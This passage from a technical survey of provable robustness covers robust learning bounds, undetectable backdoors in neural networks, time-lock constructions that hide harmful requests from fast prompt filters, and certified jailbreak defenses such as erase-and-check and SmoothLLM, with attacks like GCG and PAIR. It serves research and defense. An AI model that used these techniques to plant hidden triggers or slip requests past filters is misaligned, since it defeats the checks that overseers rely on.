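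Their general method could require a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) reduced this to a number proportional to the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same result and extended the optimal rate to cases where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the training set and combine their predictions by vote.

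Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the perfectly robust case is short. Their method trains a separate classifier on each subset of the examples and takes a majority vote. Suppose the vote fails on an altered version of an example when that example is left out. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong on that version, while every classifier trained with it is right, so an error there means the example was missing from the subset. If this happened for many examples, the classifiers would need more distinct error patterns than a class of small VC dimension can produce. With a VC dimension of v, it can happen for at most 60v examples. For v = 10 and 60,000 examples, the expected robust error is at most about 1%.

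These results are compatible with the √d gap for Gaussian data. They concern the hardest distribution for each class, where ordinary learning also needs many examples, while Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution that is very easy for ordinary learning. The bound is also useless for large neural networks that can fit any labels on their training images, because their VC dimension is at least as large as the training set.

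Robust learning can require more training runs than ordinary learning. Montasser proved that for some classes of VC dimension v, any method that relies on a standard robust training procedure must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, however much data it has. In ordinary learning, a vote among three classifiers is enough. For robust learning of linear classifiers, the number of runs needed is at most proportional to v.

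### Network size

Fitting n training examples usually takes about n adjustable parameters, one for each equation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs. If a model with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

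$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. The law assumes that the weights are not astronomically large, and that the inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, come from a distribution with concentration of measure or a mixture of such distributions.

For the proof, suppose the labels are random, each 1 or −1. By concentration, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. A function that fits the labels must be far from its average on many of the n training inputs, which has probability about e^(−nd/L²) for any one function. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so probably none of them fits unless p is at least about nd/L². The law is close to the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to place a smooth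 bump of the right height around every training input.

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. By the law, a network with 470,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of 0.9 to 9 million parameters for a robust fit. In an earlier experiment they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

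This supports the law only weakly. The jump came at about three times the 60,000 parameters needed for ordinary fitting, but less than a quarter of the law's lowest estimate. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiment measured L-infinity robustness on test images, while the law concerns L2 smoothness and the fit to training data.

They also estimate that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on the full collection of 14 million images. For the usual training set of about 1.3 million images, the estimate falls to between 1 and 10 billion. The largest LipNeXt is in this range, with 2 billion parameters, but certifies only 41.2% of images at a radius of 0.14, so a large network may be necessary but is not enough.

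The law doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise, and it depends heavily on concentration. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the lower limit on L for general bounded data is then only of order n^(1/d). For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

Several papers from 2026 extend the law of robustness. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate it. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends it to data with weaker concentration and to examples that are not independent. *The Price of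 Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers.

Larger models also do better in experiments, though not all of these experiments use worst-case attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests random noise, masks and common image corruptions, and finds that their average success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These attacks are much easier to resist than worst-case changes.

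### Computing time

Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding the right weights may take too long. This problem is separate from the NP-completeness of checking whether a trained network is robust.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that if a robust classifier exists among N candidates, exhaustive search can find it using a number of examples proportional to log N. The data of Schmidt and colleagues have essentially 2^d possible centres, so about d examples are enough, but searching through 2^d candidates is computationally infeasible.

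They also built a task that a simple linear classifier can learn without robustness, and that exhaustive search can learn robustly from few examples. No efficient algorithm can learn the task robustly if it uses only approximate averages over the data, as most training methods do, including gradient descent. The result doesn't rule out other types of efficient algorithms.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the barrier to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. In the paper's task, inputs of one class are a 0 followed by the generator's output, and inputs of the other are a 1 followed by a random string. The first bit reveals the label, so ordinary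 learning is trivial. But an attacker can set this bit to 0 on every input, so a robust classifier must distinguish the generator's output from random strings. An efficient classifier can do this with a secret key, but no efficient learner can find such a classifier from examples.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that even with the key, this classifier can efficiently undo only a fixed number of flipped bits, because it has to try every combination. They used error-correcting codes to build tasks with an efficient classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. This construction assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. They also built tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient program can compute it.

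Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier, but one efficient attack defeats every efficient learner, then the task yields a one-way function, and so a way to encrypt messages. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs yielded one, and they suggest that efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks but nobody has found the right algorithm. Robust learning of photographs could still be hard in a weaker sense, where no single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner.

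### When the attacker lacks computing time

Most certificates hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks in which a classifier is safe only because the attacker's computing power is limited. Each input comes with a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a public key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match and passes the rest to an ordinary, vulnerable classifier. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which would take far too long.

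Each input contains the public key, so an attacker could try to replace it with their own. An error-correcting code prevents this by spreading the key over so many values that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed. Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the classifier must label every input rather than reject some. They proved that any such advantage over efficient attackers requires problems in NP that are hard on average. Ordinary photographs have no signatures, and it is not known whether computational limits on attackers can help with natural tasks.

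*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector, which can reject suspicious inputs instead of labelling them, can be turned into a classifier. If the detector is robust to changes of size ε, the classifier is robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier searches within ε/2 of the input it receives for any input the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If an attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, the search succeeds because its range includes the original, which the detector accepts. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, and the detector accepts inputs that close only if they are labelled correctly.

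The search takes far too long to run on images, but it needs no additional training data, so the reduction is a useful check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which makes it much more likely that the detectors were tested against weak attacks.

The reduction fails if the detector is safe only from attackers with limited computing time. In the task with digital signatures, an exhaustive search would also find inputs with forged signatures, and the new classifier could return their wrong labels. So a detector could still be easier to build than a robust classifier if it only has to be safe from attackers with limited computing time.

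## Can an outside check be proved to catch every attack?

A defender needs the network's weights, and usually some control over its training, to compute the certificates in earlier sections. Many organisations have neither. They buy a model from a supplier, or can only query one, and rely on an outside check such as a filter to catch whatever is wrong. Theorems published since 2022 show that some of these checks must fail, but most of the theorems concern models built to defeat the check.

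### A backdoor made from digital signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can attack a classifier using digital signatures, the same tool Garg and colleagues used to protect one. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company can still sell approvals, because it has added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

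The construction works for any classifier. For example, with CIFAR-10 photographs and 512-bit signatures, the backdoored classifier reads the lowest bit of each of 512 brightness values as a possible signature of the rest of the picture, and checks it with a public key stored in the network. It returns the original classifier's label unless the signature is valid, in which case it returns a different label. To trigger the backdoor, the key holder signs the rest of the picture and writes the signature into those 512 bits, which changes each brightness value by at most one level out of 255.

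An ordinary photograph has practically no chance of carrying a valid signature, so the backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged. A tester can't find a triggering picture by searching, because that would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. This holds even if the algorithm can read the weights, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Seeing other people's triggering pictures doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own picture.

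Therefore, no efficient test that only queries the classifier can detect the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might still recognise the signature check, which this construction isn't designed to hide. But the check could be a small part of a large network, since some signature checks fit into four layers.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but the gradient of every loss is zero, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

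### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

A separate result covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i from a Gaussian distribution and the shifts b_i at random, and learns only the output weights w_i. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector k, then draws the g_i so that every product g_i · k is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, plus whole periods that make no difference. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the label.

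The vectors g_i lie in thin parallel layers along the direction of k instead of spreading out smoothly. Detecting the layers without knowing k would mean solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of quantum-resistant cryptography. If those problems are hard, no efficient test can tell an honest network of this type from a backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

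The supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the client demands a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, the network could still contain a backdoor unless the client also controls the source of randomness.

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose some training method always produced perfectly robust networks, and a trainer could make backdoored networks that no efficient test could distinguish from them. A sound verifier never approves a backdoored network. An efficient sound verifier therefore couldn't approve the robust networks either, since that would distinguish them from the backdoored ones.

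The argument does not invalidate the certificates in earlier sections. LipNeXt's certificates, for example, follow from the weights, so they are valid whoever trained the network. No one can plant a backdoor in such a network that changes the label of a certified image within its certified radius. The argument also works in reverse, so if a training method's networks pass an efficient check, undetectable backdoors of that size can't exist for that method.

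### How strong is the result about weights?

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, reports that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa found technical issues with the 2022 paper. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, explain one of them. The 2022 paper never showed that the secret key gives its owner an advantage. For the cosine network it doesn't, because anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples without the key. The same search must also succeed on honest networks, or it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. So these networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples even without a backdoor.

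The result is also limited to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to larger networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for making programs unreadable, but that technique is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated programs.

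Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that gives its owner an advantage. The owner can add a secret vector z of whole numbers to any input and get a different input with almost the same output, which is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. This could produce false matches in a system that compares inputs. The first layer multiplies the n input values by a random matrix to produce m numbers, with m much smaller than n. There are so many possible input vectors and so few output numbers that the matrix sends some nonzero vectors of whole numbers almost to zero. Finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but a trainer can choose z first and then draw a matrix that sends it almost to zero.

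Honest matrices contain such vectors too, so the tampered matrix is statistically close to an honest one. Even with unlimited computing time, a test can tell the two kinds of network apart with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this bound is about 0.1, so a test could still do somewhat better than guessing. The proof requires that training never changes the first layer, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs are whole numbers. Ordinary training adjusts the first layer, so the theorem does not cover most networks in use.

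A trainer needs control over the weights or the random numbers to hide a backdoor in this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only choose the labels of poisoned training examples can't hide one like this. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and obtain a program that also recognises them. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem. However, the defender needs representative examples of triggers, which an attacker can make hard to collect.

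### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of whole numbers, calculated modulo a large prime, so that f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). A supplier delivers a model M that is wrong on 1% of inputs, which the supplier chose. To get the answer for x, the defender draws a random r and computes

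$$M(x+r)-M(r).$$

Both x + r and r are uniformly random, so each has a 1% chance of being an input on which M is wrong. The result is therefore correct at least 98% of the time, even if M always gives the wrong answer for x. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error extremely unlikely.

Randomized smoothing doesn't give this protection because it queries the model only near x, and a dishonest trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. Smoothing does stop backdoors that need only small changes to the input, if the defender knows an upper limit on their size. But a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that survives it.

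Goldwasser and colleagues extended the method to tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or polynomial of real numbers, and to some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Their only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can test with clean examples. But they also assume that the task has a known mathematical structure, and nobody has found a suitable one for photographs or text. In *Lecture 17*, their notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Alam and Saalmann (2026) list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

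The notes also describe how to prevent backdoors during training. A trusted party provides the random numbers used in training, and the model's supplier gives a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly. Such proofs still take too much computation for large models, and they don't show that the training data hadn't been tampered with.

### Time-lock puzzles

Companies often run a smaller model alongside a language model to block harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can do this reliably. A revised version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

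Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle takes little time to create, but solving it takes a fixed large number of steps that must happen one after another. In the original version, the creator multiplies two secret primes p and q to get n, picks a number r, and publishes n and r. The solution is what remains after squaring r repeatedly, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder on division by n each time:

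$$r^{2^t}\bmod n.$$

With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver starts from 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Adding (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 to the exponent doesn't change the result, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16.

In practice, n might have 2,048 binary digits and t might be a billion. The creator then needs a few thousand steps and the solver needs a billion. Extra processors don't help much, since each squaring needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that the puzzle can't be solved faster without the primes, so this is an assumption. Quantum computers could break this version by factoring n, but newer puzzles rely on lattice problems.

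### Why a fast prompt filter can fail

A language model writes text by repeatedly calculating the probability of each possible next word and using random bits to choose one. If two words are equally likely, a random bit of 0 might select the first and 1 the second. Anyone who knows the model can read the bits back from the text. Ball and colleagues extended this to unequal probabilities, so that all the random bits can be recovered from the finished text.

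The proof takes any model that writes harmless prompts and replaces its random bits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. These bits look random to anyone who can't solve the puzzle, so the resulting prompt looks like any other harmless prompt. The proof also constructs a language model that recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If this model finds no hidden request, it answers the prompt normally.

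Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from the same MIT course, state the theorem precisely. Take any language model that uses about t steps per word and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is a modified model and a source of disguised prompts such that:

- The modified model answers a disguised request almost exactly as the original would answer the open request.
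- It answers harmless prompts as the original would, except with small probability.
- No filter that uses far fewer than t^ε sequential steps can tell disguised prompts from harmless ones noticeably better than by guessing, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

A filter that blocks the disguised prompts must therefore block almost as many harmless ones.

### What the filter theorem assumes

The required speed gap can be very large. If t is a trillion and ε is ½, the theorem covers filters limited to about a million steps. It covers a filter that takes a hundredth as many steps as the model only if ε is above 0.83. The value of ε depends on how hard the puzzle is. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter model, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. But the theorem is about sequential steps, so a difference in parameters does not show that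 the gap in steps is large enough.

The theorem also concerns a model built to decode hidden requests. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that it doesn't show that an ordinary deployed model is open to attack. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter should work whatever is inside the model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good reply for a regulator who must filter models from untrusted suppliers, but a weaker one for a developer who filters its own model and has no reason to think it contains a puzzle solver. Ball and colleagues also report that the gap between filters and the models they guard has appeared in deployed systems.

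Harmless prompts must also vary enough to hide the puzzle. If n is 2,048 bits long, n and r together are about 4,000 bits. If each word of a prompt can encode four bits, the disguised prompt needs at least 1,000 words. A service that accepts only short prompts or a fixed list of questions cannot receive a puzzle of this size.

The first version of the paper has two theorems that cover every polynomial-time filter and need neither a speed gap nor time-lock puzzles. Both require a model that cooperates with attackers. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the attacker encrypts requests with the model's public key.

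The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, because such a filter can solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that a trustworthy filter that powerful could simply replace the model, and that an untrustworthy one would need its own filter. These objections are practical and not part of the proof. A company might still prefer to run two strong models with different weaknesses.

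The impossibility result also doesn't cover defenders with access to the model's internals. The model constructed in the proof has to decrypt the request before answering, so the decrypted request appears in its internal calculations, where a monitor could look for it. But this access doesn't guarantee success, since backdoors can be hidden even from people who have the weights.

### Filtering answers and rewriting prompts

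The prompt theorem does not rule out filtering the model's answers. The constructed model answers a hidden request in ordinary text, so an output filter can block the answer if the filter can detect harmful text.

Ball and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem about output filters. For any harmless model, they construct a new model that hides time-lock puzzles in its answers, and a new measure of harm that counts an answer as harmful if solving its puzzle reveals harmful content. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can tell these answers from the harmless model's answers, even one that takes more time than the model.

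*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this proof in a way that makes its weakness clear. The construction changes both the model and the definition of harm, so answers that were harmless under the old definition become harmful under the new one. The theorem doesn't apply to weapon instructions in plain English or anything else a filter can recognise. Ball and colleagues accept this and have in mind harm that is hard to foresee, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. The proof doesn't show that such plans are as hard to recognise as encrypted text.

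The puzzle in the proof would also take exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run, so no real reader could unlock the harmful content. If the puzzle were easier, a patient reader could unlock it, but so could a filter that ran for as long as the reader worked.

Filters may also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, which could destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues' third theorem uses watermarks, hidden signals in text that survive some kinds of editing. If a suitable watermark survives every edit the filter may make, an attacker can use it to carry a harmful request past the filter to a constructed model. No known watermark survives all possible edits, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that may paraphrase freely.

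### The Defense Trilemma

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) also studied programs that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. They proved that no such program can be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. Continuous means that a small enough change to a prompt causes only a small change in the rewritten version. They checked about 360 theorems in Lean, so the mathematics is secure, but the result applies to real defenses only if they meet its assumptions.

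In the main proof, each prompt x has a harm score f(x) that varies continuously, and x is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. If the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, then some unsafe prompt z has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because f is continuous, f(z) = τ. The rewriter D is also continuous and leaves the safe prompts near z unchanged, so it must leave z unchanged too. The score of z after rewriting is therefore still τ, so z is still unsafe.

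This failure can be tiny. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, the harm score equals the number, and a prompt is safe if its score is below the threshold of 0.5. A rewriter that lowers every number above 0.5 to 0.5 fails only because 0.5 is not below the threshold. If it lowers every number above 0.49 to 0.49 instead, every output is safe, and the only safe prompts it changes are those between 0.49 and 0.5.

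Bhatt and colleagues also proved that, under a further condition, prompts well above the threshold can stay unsafe. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the rewriter, and let ℓ be the largest change in harm score per unit of distance that the rewriter moves a prompt. The rewriter moves a prompt at distance s from z by at most (K + 1)s, so it lowers the prompt's score by at most ℓ(K + 1)s. If the score rises faster than this on the way from z into the unsafe region, some prompts stay unsafe. A low ℓ means the rewriter moves prompts in directions that hardly reduce harm, so the condition mostly describes poor rewriters.

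Their experiment fits this reading. They measured harm scores for 82 combinations of two prompt features on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and simulated rewriters that move a prompt from one combination to another. A smooth rewriter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell left 68 of the 82 combinations unsafe, while a discontinuous rewriter that could jump up to eight grid steps left none unsafe.

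Most filters are discontinuous. A classifier that refuses harmful prompts passes one prompt unchanged and replaces a very similar one with a refusal. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover such classifiers, output filters, or changes to the model's training.

Real prompts don't form a connected space either, because they are sequences of separate symbols with nothing in between. Bhatt and colleagues note that harm scores measured on finitely many prompts always extend to a continuous function on a connected space. But the edge point z may then lie between real prompts, at a point no user can type.

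They also proved a version for finite sets of prompts. If a rewriter D leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. For any unsafe prompt u, the rewritten prompt D(u) is safe, so D leaves it unchanged, and both u and D(u) end up as D(u). A filter that replaces every harmful request with "Hello" is an example. The only drawback is that the model receives the same prompt for an attack as for a greeting, so a company that wants to log attacks has to do it before rewriting the prompt.

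## Can a language model be certified against jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Certificates for images cover a set of allowed changes to an original picture, such as changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel. A jailbreak has no original prompt to measure changes from, so there is no equivalent limit. The attacker may write any prompt of any length, and it can look suspicious because usually no person reads it before the model processes it.

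A successful jailbreak has no formal definition either. An image classifier fails when its label is wrong, but whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) assumes a function that returns 1 for an objectionable answer and 0 for any other. In practice, researchers search the answer for a phrase such as "Sure, here's", or have a second language model, a trained classifier or a person judge it, and all of these methods make mistakes. When Robey and colleagues garbled prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

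A certificate can cover only a limited set of changes that an attacker might make to the prompt, and it has to rely on an imperfect program to decide what is harmful.

### Erasing the attack

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds text to a harmful request. One such attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to find a nonsense string that makes the model comply when placed after the request. The string is typically 20 tokens (words or word fragments) long.

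The erase-and-check defense needs a filter that labels any text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the defense rejects the prompt.

The proof takes two sentences. If an attacker appends a suffix s of at most d tokens to a request P, one of the tested versions is exactly P. The program therefore rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the plain request, so for any collection of harmful requests,

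$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check rejects }P+s]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{the filter flags }P]\qquad\text{for every }s\text{ with }|s|\le d.$$

Computing the certified detection rate only requires running the filter on plain requests, without any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. The certified rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task. Without the erasing step, adding 12 tokens with GCG was enough to cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

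The proofs for PatchCleanser and erase-and-check both rely on one tested version of the input that doesn't contain the attack. But erase-and-check can reject a prompt when only one version is flagged, because attackers have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. Take a request of 16 tokens, about the average in AdvBench, with 20 added tokens and d = 20:

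- If the added tokens come at the end, the program checks 21 versions.
- If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, it has to try every block of up to 20 tokens, which gives 531 versions. In general, the number is about d times the length of the prompt.
- If they can be scattered, it has to try every set of up to 20 tokens, which gives about 55 billion versions.

On harmless prompts averaging 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds when the attacker could insert a block of up to 30 tokens. When the attacker could scatter the inserted tokens through the prompt, it took 4.6 seconds with a limit of four tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six.

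More checks also mean more false alarms. Erasing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that any good filter should flag. Kumar and colleagues report that, with d = 20 and added text only at the end, the defense still accepted 97% to 98% of harmless prompts, but those prompts were simple questions, such as how solar energy works. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested erase-and-check on a benchmark of detailed instructions. The defense lowered the share that Qwen2.5-7B followed correctly from 61.6% to 34.4%.

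The certificate holds no matter how the attacker found the added text, so in that respect it is as strong as the certificates for images. But it covers only requests that the filter flags in their plain form, and an attacker can reword the request instead of adding to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that broke a different defense by asking for a document in a spy thriller, in which a scientist lists ways to make "disruptive materials" from readily available resources. If the filter doesn't flag such a prompt or any of its shortened versions, the certificate doesn't apply.

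### An assumption about attacks

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge labels the answers, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Robey and colleagues designed it after noticing that replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix cut the attack's success rate to below 1% on two models.

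The method resembles randomized smoothing, but its guarantee is of a different kind. The image theorem holds for every attack within the certified radius. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Let α be the probability that a random copy changes that many. The defense then succeeds with probability

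$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t},$$

which is the chance that at least half of the copies defeat the attack. With ten copies, α = 0.8 gives 99.4%, while α = 0.4 gives only 37%.

The assumption describes the attack, not the model, so an attacker can evade the certificate by finding a prompt that still works with typing errors in it. A persuasive prompt in plain English usually does. In the PAIR attack, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna.

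GCG does not fully satisfy the assumption either. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often GCG prompts still worked on Llama 2 after k random replacements in the suffix. The success rate fell gradually, and their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, not zero. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε.

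In the worked example, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. The program changes 24 of the prompt's 240 characters, 100 of which belong to the suffix. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix with probability 98%, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98 = 93%. With ten copies, the formula gives the defense a success rate above 99.99%.

That figure deserves little trust, because the 5% is an average over many known attacks, while the formula applies only if the rate is 5% for each attack. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives every random change and the others survive none. The average is still 5%, but the vote fails against the surviving suffix every time, so the defense stops 95% of attacks instead of 99.99%. An attacker would keep using the suffix that works. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes, and they tested only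 models with 7 billion parameters.

### The smoothing defenses of 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy and fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from the rest. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, works like the defenses that show a classifier only a few random pixels or words. Its proof assumes nothing about the attack except how many tokens the attack replaces.

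For Llama-3-8B with 70% of the tokens visible, one table lists an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG, and another lists a median of 8. The defense lowers accuracy on benign prompts from 96.5% to 94.1% and raises response time from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds. Each certificate uses 100,000 samples.

These radii don't follow from the proof. Let ρ be the share of copies in which every replaced token is hidden. The vote count used for patches then requires the original lead to be more than 2(1 − ρ) of the votes. Cheng and colleagues derive this condition correctly, but their theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. With 70% of the tokens visible, a single replaced token is hidden in 30% of the copies, so the required lead is 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the proof doesn't cover even one replaced token.

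The defense has to hide more than half of the user's tokens to tolerate even one replaced token. When only 10% are visible, the correct condition allows a radius of at most six tokens. The model then scores 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9% when 70% are visible. Guessing would score about 25%.

Lin and colleagues take a different approach, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. Their program garbles characters and words in each copy and then repairs the text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. The repair step corresponds to the denoiser in the image defenses. Their theorem states that the vote refuses a harmful prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability

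$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}.$$

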